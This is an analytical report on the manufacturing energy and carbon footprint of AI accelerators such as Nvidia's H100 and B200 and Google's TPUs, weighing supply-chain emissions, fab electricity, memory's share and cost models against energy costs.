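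Emissions per exaFLOP fell 2.93-fold in a little over four years, or by a factor of about 1.28 a year. Total emissions therefore rise if the fleet's work grows by more than about 28% a year and the grid stays the same. Most people would guess that AI work is growing faster than that, but the paper does not measure the growth of a real fleet.

Growth raises manufacturing's share of total emissions, as it does for a company that doubles its v5p purchases every year. In the growing-work case, embodied emissions make up about 47% of everything emitted by November 2024, compared with about 11% of one v6e's emissions over six years. The exact share depends on the same doubtful multiplier.

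### Nvidia's supply chain

In September 2026 the climate analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), in *NVIDIA'S AI Climate hoax*, presented a report by eight campaign groups which found, from Nvidia's own disclosures, that the company's supply-chain emissions had risen 725% since 2020. They reached 10.7 million tonnes CO2e in the latest year, which implies a starting point of about 1.3 million tonnes.

Companies report these emissions under Scope 3, the accounting category for emissions by a company's suppliers and customers. Nvidia's latest sustainability report lists three years of figures. The company's fiscal year 2026 ended in January 2026.

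| Fiscal year | All reported Scope 3 (million tonnes CO2e) | Of which purchased goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| 2025 | 6.91 | 6.04 |
| 2026 | 10.70 | 9.30 |

Nvidia's emissions from purchased goods rose 2.89-fold in two years, probably because it sold more hardware and because each piece caused more emissions. Going by Nvidia's product footprints, making an H100 emits 164 kg CO2e and making a B200 emits 284 kg, a 1.73-fold increase per chip. If Nvidia had sold only H100s in fiscal 2024 and only B200s in fiscal 2026, higher emissions per chip would explain a factor of 1.73 and higher sales the remaining 1.67.

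The true split probably leans further towards volume, since Nvidia sold a mixture of products in both years and its sustainability report has no unit sales. Nvidia calculates that embodied emissions per unit of computation fell 24% from the H100 board to the B200 board. Embodied emissions per chip rose and the total nearly tripled, even though emissions per FLOP fell.

Until fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated the emissions from purchased goods entirely from spending, multiplying the dollars it paid for each type of product by an average emissions factor. With that method, a rise in the price of memory chips looks like a rise in emissions. For fiscal 2026 Nvidia replaced it with suppliers' own data for key components, and it also revised some of the earlier figures. Part of the 725% may therefore reflect higher prices or the change of method. Revenue provides a partial check on the growth. The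 energy-intensity figures in Nvidia's report imply that revenue rose 3.5-fold, from about $61 billion in fiscal 2024 to $215 billion in fiscal 2026. Reported Scope 3 emissions rose 2.9-fold, so emissions per dollar of sales fell by about 16%.

A rough comparison of Nvidia's reported emissions with its product footprints gives some support to the view that manufacturing is undercounted. If Nvidia had earned its entire $215 billion from B200s at $40,000 each, the H100's price at release, it would have sold about 5.4 million of them. Making them would have emitted about 1.5 million tonnes, at 284 kg each. Nvidia reports 9.3 million tonnes for purchased goods and services across the company, about six times as much. Servers, racks, network equipment and gaming cards must account for some of the gap, as they may cause more emissions per dollar than a costly accelerator does. The rest may be because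 spending-based estimates are too high or because the product footprints are too low. Published data aren't enough to determine which, so estimates of AI hardware's footprint that multiply chips by kilograms per chip may be too low.

In Verheyden and Eeckhout's growing-work case, the emissions from making a new generation of chips rise about 226-fold between the v4i and the v6e. Nvidia's supply-chain emissions rose 8.25-fold over a longer period. Emissions from its AI products must have grown faster than the total, because gaming cards made up much of its business in 2020, but a 226-fold rise is hard to reconcile with its accounts.

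Nvidia's Scope 3 total omits the electricity that customers use to run its chips, so the campaign groups estimated the resulting emissions themselves. Joshi compares their result for 2025 with the emissions of Russia's state-owned coal company. *Empreinte carbone de NVIDIA* (Mathilde Saliou, 2026), an article for the French technology site Next, reports that these emissions could be up to twice as large as those from the supply chain. If so, manufacturing and the rest of the supply chain would still cause at least a third of the combined total. That is well above the 9% for a single v5p on Google's location-based count, as expected for a fleet that is growing quickly. Nvidia did not respond to the campaigners' request for comment before publication.

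In December 2026 Nvidia announced that it had reached the thresholds of both its climate targets ahead of its 2030 deadline. According to Nvidia's *Every Watt Counts* (2026), one target is to halve emissions from its own sites and purchased electricity. Those emissions were 10,390 tonnes in fiscal 2026 after counting clean-power purchases, or about 0.1% of the company's reported total. The other target is to cut emissions from customers' use of its GPUs by 75% per petaflop of computing performance, so total emissions from use can rise even if Nvidia meets it. Neither target covers the 9.3 million tonnes from purchased goods and services.

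## The view that capital cost matters more than embodied energy

Nvidia's customers pay for those purchased goods and services in the price of each chip. People who put capital cost first start from that price and count in dollars. They argue that energy is such a small part of the bill that hardware prices limit buyers long before energy costs do.

Epoch AI has done much of the published work behind this view. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what companies spent on training leading models up to 2023. It assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, and counts the value lost during a training run as part of that run's cost. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run accounts for only $40 million, including electricity. Across the leading models,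 accelerators made up 44% of this cost, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%. Adding salaries and earlier experiments for four of the models reduced electricity's share to between 2% and 6%.

Later work reaches the same conclusion. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that "energy costs are small relative to hardware costs" and infers that companies able to pay for chips can probably pay for power. *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by CRA, a consultancy that advises the energy industry, acknowledges that "capacity and energy costs may be a relatively small factor". These comparisons are between the cost of hardware and the cost of the electricity that runs it, so extending them to embodied energy requires a separate calculation.

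### The annual cost of one accelerator

The cost of owning an accelerator for a year is:

annual cost per accelerator = (hardware and building cost ÷ useful life) + electricity + staff and maintenance

Epoch AI models the cost of an American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 B200 accelerators each. Its *Methodology* gives the capital cost as $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the building, land and grid connection. The $12 billion matches CRA's estimate of $12 million per megawatt.

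Nvidia rates each B200 in these racks at up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the other computing equipment, which gives 2.09 kilowatts per accelerator. One gigawatt therefore supports about 479,000 accelerators, and each accelerator's share of the capital is about $54,000 for servers and networking and $25,000 for the site. The $54,000 figure is plausible because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip alone in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*.

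Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average and that the PUE is 1.14, so each accelerator uses about 14,800 kWh a year. That electricity costs about $1,200 at 8.34 cents per kWh, an average of 2024 industrial prices weighted towards the states with the most data centre projects. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts all operating costs at $0.9 billion a year, which leaves roughly $600 per accelerator for staff, maintenance, taxes and smaller items.

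| Annual cost per accelerator | Cost spread evenly | With return to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $10,900 | $13,000 |
| Building, land and grid connection | $1,300 | $3,300 |
| Electricity | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Staff, maintenance and other | $600 | $600 |
| Total | $14,000 | $18,100 |

The middle column applies the formula with useful lives of five years for the hardware and twenty for the site. The right-hand column uses Epoch AI's annual charges of 24% of the purchase price for hardware and 13% for the site, which repay the investment and give investors a return. Its total is close to the $17,700 implied by Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt.

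Electricity accounts for 9% of the first total and 7% of the second. At 15 cents per kWh, the annual bill would rise by about $1,000, or 7% of the first total. Electricity would have to cost about 82 cents per kWh, ten times the price Epoch AI uses, to match the evenly spread capital cost. The hardware's useful life matters more than the power price. Epoch AI's total for the whole site rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

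The electricity figure may be somewhat low. It assumes that the whole site draws about 2 times the chips' rated power, while Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5 when it estimates the power needs of all AI chips. The higher multiplier would add about $300 a year, which would leave electricity at about a tenth of the total.

### What the embodied energy costs

The price of an accelerator already includes whatever its makers paid for energy. Making one probably takes between a few hundred and 2,000 kWh. At 10 to 15 cents per kWh, 2,000 kWh costs $200 to $300, which is less than 1% of the $54,000 price of the accelerator and its share of the server and network. At 15 cents per kWh, energy would make up 10% of that price only if factories used about 36,000 kWh per accelerator, 18 times the top of the range.

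A deliberately high estimate gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI processors, used 24 billion kWh in 2023 and produced several million GPUs. Assigning all of that electricity to four million GPUs, even though TSMC also makes other chips, gives 6,000 kWh per GPU, worth $600 to $900. A finished accelerator could take more, because this estimate excludes its memory, which other companies make, mainly in South Korea and Japan according to Greenpeace's *Chipping Point* (2025). But even if the memory took as much electricity again, the total would cost less than $2,000.

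A carbon price of $100 per tonne on both embodied and operating emissions would raise the annual cost by about 4%, too little to change many purchases. The 284 kg that Nvidia reports for making a B200 would cost $28. A full tonne, roughly what Google reports for a v5p with its share of the host and building, would cost $100, or $20 a year over five years. Most of the increase would come from operation. The accelerator's electricity emits about 5.1 tonnes a year at 345 grams per kWh, Google's location-based average for 2024, and those emissions would cost $510.

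Emissions can be large even when these sums are small. At five tonnes a year per accelerator, a one-gigawatt site emits about 2.4 million tonnes a year, even though the electricity that causes them makes up less than a tenth of the owner's costs.

### Why price is a poor guide to energy

When nobody has measured a product's embodied energy, analysts can estimate it by multiplying the product's price by the energy its industry uses per dollar of sales. This is called revenue-based allocation. Physical allocation instead divides a factory's energy among its products by something that drives energy use, such as wafer area or the number of processing steps.

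Suppose a fab makes one wafer of phone chips and one of AI chips, and each wafer takes 1,500 kWh. The phone wafer sells for $5,000 and the AI wafer for $20,000. Physical allocation assigns 1,500 kWh to each. Revenue-based allocation assigns the AI wafer 2,400 of the 3,000 kWh, because it earns 80% of the revenue. That is 60% more than it took to make, and the phone wafer gets the remaining 600 kWh.

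Estimating a chip's embodied energy from its price overstates the energy more when the seller's margin is high. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the chip's price as gross margin, which implies a price of about $32,000. An analyst who applies a factory's energy per dollar to $32,000 instead of $6,400 gets an estimate five times too high. The margin pays for chip design and software as well as profit. Design uses electricity, but Nvidia's own sites and purchased power cause only about 0.1% of its reported emissions after counting clean-power purchases.

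The mismatch is larger for TSMC's part of the work. In Epoch AI's breakdown, TSMC's logic die costs less than $960 and its advanced packaging costs $1,100. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost?*, an article on research by the brokerage Bernstein, gives a similar estimate, putting the chip foundry's revenue at $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or about $2,300 per accelerator. Multiplying the whole $32,000 by TSMC's energy per dollar of sales would give a result about 15 times too high for TSMC's share.

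Scarcity can distort the estimate too. Memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in 2026, according to *The finances of AI*. Either more memory per chip or higher memory prices would raise that share, but only more memory takes more energy to make.

Production cost is a better guide to embodied energy than price is. Memory accounts for 45% of the B200's production cost and 49% of the manufacturing emissions of Nvidia's eight-chip B200 board, though the similarity may be partly coincidence. But outsiders have to estimate production costs, and their estimates differ. For the H100, TechRadar cites an investment firm's figure of $3,320, while Cottier and colleagues estimate about $5,300.

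The estimate also depends on whose spending the analyst starts from. Nvidia's older spending-based method used what the company paid its suppliers, so it left out Nvidia's own margin. A cloud company that applied the same method to its Nvidia invoices would treat that margin as manufacturing spending.

An advantage of revenue-based estimates is that their industry-wide averages include suppliers' suppliers, which physical inventories often miss. Allocating energy by wafer area alone can also underestimate the energy used to make advanced chips, because finer circuits need more processing steps. Neither problem justifies anything close to a fivefold markup.

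### Whether money or power limits buyers

Hardware can be the largest cost without being what limits buyers, and the evidence that money is running short is mixed. When The Information, a technology news site, introduced a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing, it called capital the emerging bottleneck and cited Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in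 the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Many people in the industry reply that power is the tighter limit. Cottier and colleagues themselves warn that power may be hard to obtain even though it is a small share of cost. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's designers now rank performance per watt above performance per dollar because power is scarce.

Epoch AI's cost model shows why owners might buy more efficient chips even though electricity is cheap. Suppose a new chip does 20% more work per watt but costs 30% more per watt to buy. Filling a one-gigawatt site with it would add about $1.9 billion to the site's annual cost of $8.5 billion, so each unit of computation would cost about 2% more. An owner who can get more power would do better to keep buying the old chip and build a larger site. An owner limited to one gigawatt would choose the new chip if the extra computation earned more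 than $1.9 billion a year.

Power is scarce mainly because connecting to it takes time. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median American power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. It also quotes Huang's prediction that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". In 2025 Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, which it called "a significant challenge". Nvidia and Anthropic have a stake in these warnings because they would benefit from faster connections, but the longer waits are independent evidence.

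Even so, companies can pay to avoid some of the delay. Ostrovsky points to xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and treats energy prices as secondary. By Epoch AI's figures, a site of that size spends about $59 million a year on electricity. Its owner could therefore pay double the grid price for eight years and still lose less than by waiting one year for a cheaper connection.

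## How much energy and carbon it takes to make an accelerator

Making an accelerator takes roughly a few hundred to 2,000 kWh, and even at the top of that range the energy costs little next to the accelerator's price. A narrower estimate requires data from the factories. Accelerator makers don't publish how much energy goes into a finished product, so analysts start with the electricity a fab uses per square centimetre of silicon and work out how much silicon each accelerator needs.

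### From silicon to server

Refiners melt very pure silicon, grow it into a single crystal and saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers. Each wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of 707 square centimetres. A fab builds circuits on the wafers by repeating a short cycle. One machine deposits a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), another etches away the material that the pattern leaves unprotected, and another polishes the surface flat for the next layer. Garcia Bardon (2020), in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Footprint*, a lecture from the Belgian research centre imec, puts the total at up to 1,500 steps.

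Chip manufacturing processes, or nodes, have names such as 7 nm and 5 nm, and lower numbers mean finer circuits. At the most advanced nodes, fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which takes a lot of electricity to make. According to TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment ‘Budgets’ of Chipmaking*, tens of kilowatts of laser power yield a few hundred watts of usable light, and less than 2% of the initial energy reaches the wafer. Slides from imec, published by the chip industry's trade association SEMI (2024), list the lithography scanner as the largest user of electricity in making a 3 nm wafer.

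EUV also saves energy, because without it fabs have to print a fine layer in several passes, each with its own deposition and etching. Even after accounting for this, imec found that electricity use per wafer rises 3.46-fold between the 28 nm and 2 nm nodes. Ultrapure water use rises 2.3-fold and greenhouse gas emissions 2.5-fold.

Dust and small changes in temperature can ruin the circuits, so a fab also runs air filters, humidity control, cooling and vacuum pumps around the clock. The best-known figures for electricity per square centimetre, from a 2020 paper by Garcia Bardon and colleagues, include support equipment such as cooling and pumps. Alex de Vries, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, lists the figures in Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, which accompanies *Chipping Point*.

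| Node | Electricity (kWh per cm²) | Electricity (kWh per 300 mm wafer) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 0.943 | 667 |
| 10 nm | 1.465 | 1,036 |
| 7 nm with EUV | 2.098 | 1,483 |
| 5 nm | 2.871 | 2,030 |
| 3 nm | 3.273 | 2,314 |

A finer node also fits more transistors into each square centimetre, so the energy per transistor can fall while the energy per wafer rises. Tech Design Forums' *Sustainability work puts numbers on chipmaking production at IEDM* makes this point about a later imec study, which compared nodes using a die (a single chip cut from a wafer) of fixed size. A fixed size is the fairer comparison for accelerators because Nvidia already makes its dies almost as large as a scanner can print, and it uses finer circuits to fit more onto the die instead of shrinking it.

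Fabs can cut the energy per wafer by changing their recipes. Gallagher (2025), also of imec, compares a recipe that repeatedly oxidises silicon with ozone and then dissolves the oxide in acid to one that does both in a single step. She counts the electricity for the process separately from that for the surrounding fab, because a shorter recipe can save both.

Emissions also depend on how much fluorinated gas escapes from the fab. One of these gases, nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), causes about 17,000 times as much warming as the same mass of carbon dioxide, according to imec (2022). Generating the electricity to make a 5 nm wafer emits about 1,030 kg CO2e at the industry average of 0.509 kg per kWh that the SEMI slides use. Leaking about 61 grams of NF3 per wafer would cause the same amount of warming.

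Fabs install abatement equipment to break down the gases in their exhaust. In the SEMI slides, direct emissions from a 3 nm wafer are large without abatement, but electricity becomes the main source of emissions if the fab abates all the gases. If the fab also switches to clean electricity, upstream materials and waste account for a much larger share of the remaining emissions. On the French grid, at 0.052 kg per kWh, the electricity for the same 5 nm wafer would emit only about 106 kg.

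Other fluorinated compounds are harder to allocate to a particular chip. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), a model of these chemicals in chipmaking, includes the fluids that carry heat away from fab equipment. It estimates their use at 0.0025 grams an hour for each watt of heat, so machines giving off 10 kilowatts would need 25 grams an hour. Use depends on heat and processing time, and very little on die area.

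After the last layer, the fab tests the dies and discards those that don't work. Yield is the share that work, and it falls quickly as dies get larger, because a single defect can spoil a whole die. A common estimate, the Murphy model, is:

yield = ((1 − e^(−*AD*)) ÷ *AD*)²

where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. With *D* at 0.1, a 1.2 cm² die has a yield of 89%, a 3.8 cm² die 69% and an 8.2 cm² die, about the size of the H100's processor, 46%. Chip designers can avoid some of this loss by assembling a processor from several small dies, known as chiplets. *CarbonClarity* (2025) estimates that chiplets can cut the average embodied carbon of a server processor by up to 39%.

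To make HBM, memory makers thin their dies, stack eight or more on a base die and connect the layers with vertical wires. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon that contains only wiring. TSMC calls its version of this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). The packages are so large that only nine H100s fit on one 300 mm wafer.

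A failed assembly at this stage wastes all its working parts. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, modelled a package like AMD's MI300X accelerator and assumed that each attachment succeeds 99% of the time. A memory stack with 13 dies is then assembled successfully 0.99^13, or 88%, of the time. The final package has 12 parts to attach, so 11% of assemblies fail.

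Other factories solder the package and its power regulators onto a circuit board and fit a copper heat sink. An H100 or B200 system has eight of these modules on one baseboard, and a server maker adds the host processors, memory, network cards and case. The host accounts for a substantial part of the total manufacturing emissions. For Google's TPU v5e, Schneider and colleagues estimated 747 kg CO2e for making a tray of four accelerators and 782 kg for making the host tray that serves two such trays.

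### The electricity in one H100

The bottom-up estimate of the energy needed to make an accelerator is:

energy per accelerator = (kWh per cm² × die area ÷ yield) + memory + packaging

The H100's processor has an area of 8.14 cm² and is made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process. Only 57 of these rectangular dies fit on a round wafer. They cover about two thirds of its area, but the fab has to process the whole wafer. Dividing the wafer's 707 cm² by 57 gives 12.4 cm² per die, so the first term, the processor's share, should be 2.871 × 12.4 ÷ 0.464, or 77 kWh. Using only the die's own area would give 50 kWh, which is too low.

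The table applies de Vries's assumptions to the whole chip. It allows for a 1% loss in packaging but includes no energy for packaging itself.

| Part of the H100 | Wafer area per die (cm²) | kWh per cm² | Yield | Dies needed | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 12.4 | 2.871 | 46.4% | 1 | 78 |
| Memory dies | 1.49 | 1.465 | 80% | 40 | 110 |
| Memory base dies | 1.49 | 1.465 | 80% | 5 | 14 |
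| Total | | | | | 201 |

An H100 running at 700 watts uses this much electricity in 12 days. Memory accounts for 61% of the total even though each memory die takes less than 3 kWh to make, because the accelerator needs 40 of them, plus their base dies.

Three of the inputs are open to doubt, including the 46.4% yield, which is based on scrapping every defective processor. Designers commonly include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones, so Nvidia can probably sell many of the defective processors. At an effective yield of 80%, the processor would take 45 kWh to make and the whole H100 about 169 kWh.

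The memory estimate is also uncertain, because de Vries had no electricity data for memory wafers and used the figure for a 10 nm logic process instead. This uncertainty matters more than the processor's yield, since memory accounts for the larger part of the total.

Leaving out packaging energy, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. An interposer takes up a ninth of a wafer, so even if that wafer took as much electricity as a finished 28 nm logic wafer, the interposer would add only about 75 kWh. It should add much less, because it has no transistors and few layers of wiring. A reasonable range for the H100's silicon is therefore about 170 to 275 kWh, unless the memory figure is badly wrong.

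The boards, copper and host server add to this, but their energy can only be estimated from emissions. Google attributes 884 kg CO2e to making and shipping a TPU v5p and its share of the host. If all of that came from electricity at 0.45 kg per kWh, roughly the average of the East Asian grids where most chips are made, it would take about 2,000 kWh. The real electricity use is probably much lower, since escaped gases and jet fuel cause some of the emissions. The range therefore runs from a few hundred kWh for a chip alone to 2,000 kWh, a high estimate for a chip with its share of a server.

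### A year's output, inferred from packaging

Nvidia doesn't publish how many accelerators it makes. De Vries inferred the number from TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which limited the supply of AI chips in 2023 and 2024. He multiplied the highest reported monthly capacity for each year by 12, which gave 156,000 packaging wafers for 2023 and 480,000 for 2024. He then subtracted a tenth of capacity for Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, and the wafers needed for the shipments analysts reported for each product. He assigned the rest to Nvidia's A100 in 2023 and its H200 in 2024.

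Multiplying the resulting number of chips by the electricity needed for each gives the totals that Greenpeace published.

| Accelerator | Units in 2023 | Units in 2024 | Electricity per unit (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 651,000 | – | 149 |
| Nvidia H100 | 600,000 | 1,750,000 | 201 |
| Nvidia H200 | – | 1,314,000 | 226 |
| Nvidia B100 and B200 | – | 450,000 | 353 |
| AMD MI300X | – | 500,000 | 321 |
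| Total electricity | 218 GWh | 984 GWh | |

The B200 entry needs a correction because Greenpeace lists 450,000 units, but its wafer counts match 495,000. The table's 353 kWh per unit uses the larger number. Dividing the 984 GWh by the listed total of about 4.0 million units gives an average of 245 kWh each, about what a unit running at 700 watts uses in 15 days. Using the larger B200 count lowers the average only to 242 kWh.

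The electricity used to make accelerators rose 4.5-fold in a year. The number of accelerators made rose 3.2-fold, and each one took 1.4 times as much electricity on average, because the newer models contain more silicon.

The yearly totals are much less certain than the figure per chip. Multiplying year-end capacity by 12 overstates what TSMC could package over the year, because it was expanding quickly, and de Vries deliberately chose the highest figures to capture the upper limit. If capacity had grown steadily during 2024 from 13,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, TSMC could have processed about 318,000 wafers. After the same subtractions, the remaining wafers would be enough for only about 15,000 H200s instead of 1.3 million. The 2024 total would fall by 30%, to about 690 GWh, while the average per accelerator would hardly change, at 254 kWh.

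Greenpeace's totals also exclude custom chips such as Google's TPUs, as well as host processors, ordinary memory and flash storage, because de Vries could not separate AI demand from other demand for these components or find full specifications for the custom chips. They also leave out packaging, circuit boards, copper, the refining of raw materials, and cheaper GPUs that don't need CoWoS. An industry study that de Vries cites for market share put Nvidia's 2023 shipments of data-centre GPUs at 3.76 million, three times the number in his estimate.

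Greenpeace calculated manufacturing emissions using the average grid intensity in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Emissions rose from 99,200 tonnes CO2e in 2023 to 453,600 tonnes in 2024, when they averaged about 113 kg per accelerator. These figures cover only electricity, not escaped gases or materials.

*The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025), from the research firm TechInsights, puts the emissions from making AI GPUs at 1.8 million tonnes in 2024, four times Greenpeace's figure. Counting gases and materials might double Greenpeace's figure but would not quadruple it. The article implies a footprint of roughly 150 kg for an H100, so 1.8 million tonnes would equal the emissions from making 12 million of them. TechInsights therefore probably counts many more chips than Greenpeace does.

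### Nvidia's footprints and the weight of memory

Nvidia published a carbon footprint for its eight-GPU H100 board in 2025, and one for the B200 board followed that July. Consultants at WSP calculated both, and a third party reviewed them.

| Source of emissions | H100 board (kg CO2e) | B200 board (kg CO2e) | Increase (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 546 | 1,123 | 577 |
| Processors and other chips | 332 | 643 | 311 |
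| Cooling parts | 230 | 267 | 37 |
| Assembly | 113 | 127 | 14 |
| Other parts and transport | 91 | 114 | 23 |
| Total | 1,312 | 2,274 | 962 |
| Per GPU | 164 | 284 | 120 |

Nvidia has described decreases in emissions from memory, chips and cooling parts between the two generations. These decreases must be per unit of computation, because emissions from all three rose per board.

Memory accounts for 60% of the increase in emissions from the H100 to the B200, and its share of the total rose from 42% to 49%. That share rose mainly because emissions from all the chips roughly doubled while those from cooling parts and assembly hardly changed. Memory's share of chip emissions alone rose only from 62% to 64%. In Greenpeace's electricity figures, memory's share fell from 61% to 56%, because the B200 has twice as many processor dies as the H100 but only 1.6 times as many memory stacks.

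Schneider and colleagues at Google found that emissions from making HBM rose 95% between the TPU v4 and v5p, while emissions from making the processor rose about 70%. Together they rose 80%, which implies that HBM's share of the two grew modestly, from roughly 40% to 43%. HBM capacity tripled, so emissions per gigabyte fell by about a third as memory makers fitted more data into each square centimetre.

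Memory could account for a larger share of embodied emissions as stacks get taller. The H100's stacks have eight memory dies each, while the package that Watson and colleagues modelled has eight stacks of 12. Memory dies cause 53% of that package's embodied emissions, and all the logic dies together cause 28%.

Watson and colleagues then doubled the package's processors and memory in two ways. Placing the extra parts side by side on a package twice as large raised embodied emissions by 141%, because larger interposers and more attachments mean more failures. Stacking processors on top of each other and using taller memory stacks raised emissions by only 89%. Peak FLOP/s doubled in both designs, so embodied emissions per peak FLOP/s rose by about a fifth in the wide design and fell by about 5% in the stacked one. In simulated training runs, the wide design was 7% to 14% faster than the stacked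 one, which is not enough to make up for its 28% higher emissions. The model leaves out the extra energy for thinning memory dies and the risk that taller stacks crack, so it probably understates the emissions from stacking.

Nvidia has published no footprint for anything newer than the B200 board. Its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*, from June 2026, lists footprints for only two boards and describes plans to assess more products. This still leaves a gap in the data, because Nvidia now sells whole racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, and its next generation, Rubin, will also come in racks. Racks contain host processors, switches and liquid cooling that neither board footprint includes.

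### Why the published footprints disagree

Estimates for a single accelerator range from 128 kg to more than a tonne of CO2e. Most of them describe different things.

| Estimate | kg CO2e per accelerator | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for GPUs | 150 | One card |
| Falk and colleagues, A100 | 128 | One card, to the factory gate |
| Nvidia, H100 | 164 | An eighth of a board, to the factory gate |
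| Nvidia, B200 | 284 | An eighth of a board, to the factory gate |
| Schneider and colleagues, five TPUs | 208–585 | One TPU with its share of the tray, including freight |
| *Green500*, H100 | about 1,210 | A share of a whole cluster |

The 150 kg figure became common after researchers used it to estimate the carbon footprint of training the language model BLOOM. Schneider and colleagues traced it to a source that calls it an "arbitrary carbon footprint value". Falk and colleagues got 141 kg for an A100 after adding air freight and disposal to their 128 kg, but the two figures are probably close by coincidence.

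The cluster figure is higher mostly because it covers more equipment. *Green500* (2026) puts the embodied emissions of the Kuma cluster at 387 tonnes, including 80 servers with H100s, administration servers, network, storage and spare parts. Spread over six years of continuous use, that is 23 grams per GPU-hour, which implies 320 GPUs and about 1,210 kg per GPU. The GPU boards that Nvidia assessed would account for about 14% of the total.

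Counting the same items for both also removes much of the gap between the carbon figures for Nvidia's chips and Google's smaller ones. Google's 238 kg for a v5e includes about 51 kg for freight. Chips and cooling parts make up 62% of the other 187 kg, or about 116 kg, and the rest is the tray's mainboard, enclosure and network parts. For an H100, chips and cooling parts come to about 139 kg, more than for the v5e, as expected for a chip with five times as much HBM.

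The v5p's 585 kg is harder to explain. It is more than three times Nvidia's figure for the H100, but the v5p has only 20% more HBM. At Nvidia's rate of about 0.85 kg per gigabyte, the v5p's 96 gigabytes would account for about 82 kg. Even if freight and tray parts add as much as they do for the v5e, roughly 380 kg would remain for the processor and its cooling. Larger trays, heavier cooling equipment, lower yields or less effective abatement could account for some of the remainder, but Google doesn't disclose the die size or the yield.

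The choice of emission factor for memory can change an estimate more than any of these details. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) uses 5 kg CO2e per gigabyte of HBM2, the generation that Nvidia used in the A100. At that rate, the H100's 80 gigabytes would account for 400 kg, more than twice Nvidia's total for the whole GPU. The paper's table for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku implies 7 kg per gigabyte. Google's emissions per gigabyte fell by only about a third from the v4 to the v5p, so the H100's newer memory is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

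Estimates with similar totals can also disagree about the parts. Falk and colleagues attribute about 5 kg of the A100's footprint to its heat sink, while Nvidia attributes about 29 kg per GPU to the H100's cooling parts. For circuit boards, the A100 figure is higher, at 8 kg per card compared with about 1 kg per GPU for the H100. Nvidia's cooling category covers the whole baseboard, and Falk and colleagues may count small components with the circuit board, but published data don't show whether these differences are enough to explain the gaps.

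Several of the estimates share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nvidia used the public version of imec's fab model, Google used the same model with its own private inputs, and Greenpeace used imec's earlier figures for electricity. Nvidia's H100 and B200 footprints differ by a factor of 1.73 and Greenpeace's electricity figures by 1.75, but an error in imec's data could affect both pairs in the same way. Falk and colleagues used a different database for their chips.

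Nvidia emphasises that it collected data directly from suppliers for components making up more than 92% of the H100 board's weight. Weight is a poor measure of coverage because most of the board's 24 kg is metal, while memory and chips weigh very little but cause two thirds of the emissions. Nvidia also does not name memory, the largest source of emissions, in its list of components with supplier data, although the category "key ICs" may include some of it.

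Greenpeace's electricity estimate conflicts with Nvidia's reported footprint. At the Taiwanese and South Korean grid averages, Greenpeace's 201 kWh would emit about 92 kg CO2e. Nvidia reports 110 kg per GPU for all memory and chips, including gases, materials and network chips. Electricity would then cause more than 80% of these emissions, but it causes only about half of TSMC's. An 80% processor yield would lower the electricity emissions to about 75 kg, which explains only part of the difference. Suppliers' clean power purchases might explain some of the rest, if Nvidia credits them in its footprint, and Greenpeace's assumption about memory wafers might be too high.

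Better data from the memory makers would help resolve this. De Vries also wanted to calculate market-based emissions but dropped the idea, because SK hynix reports electricity emissions only on a location basis, Micron only on a market basis, and neither reports AI products separately. Figures vary widely even for ordinary servers, which have been assessed more often. Schneider and colleagues cite a review of six servers with embodied emissions ranging from 423 to 15,593 kg.

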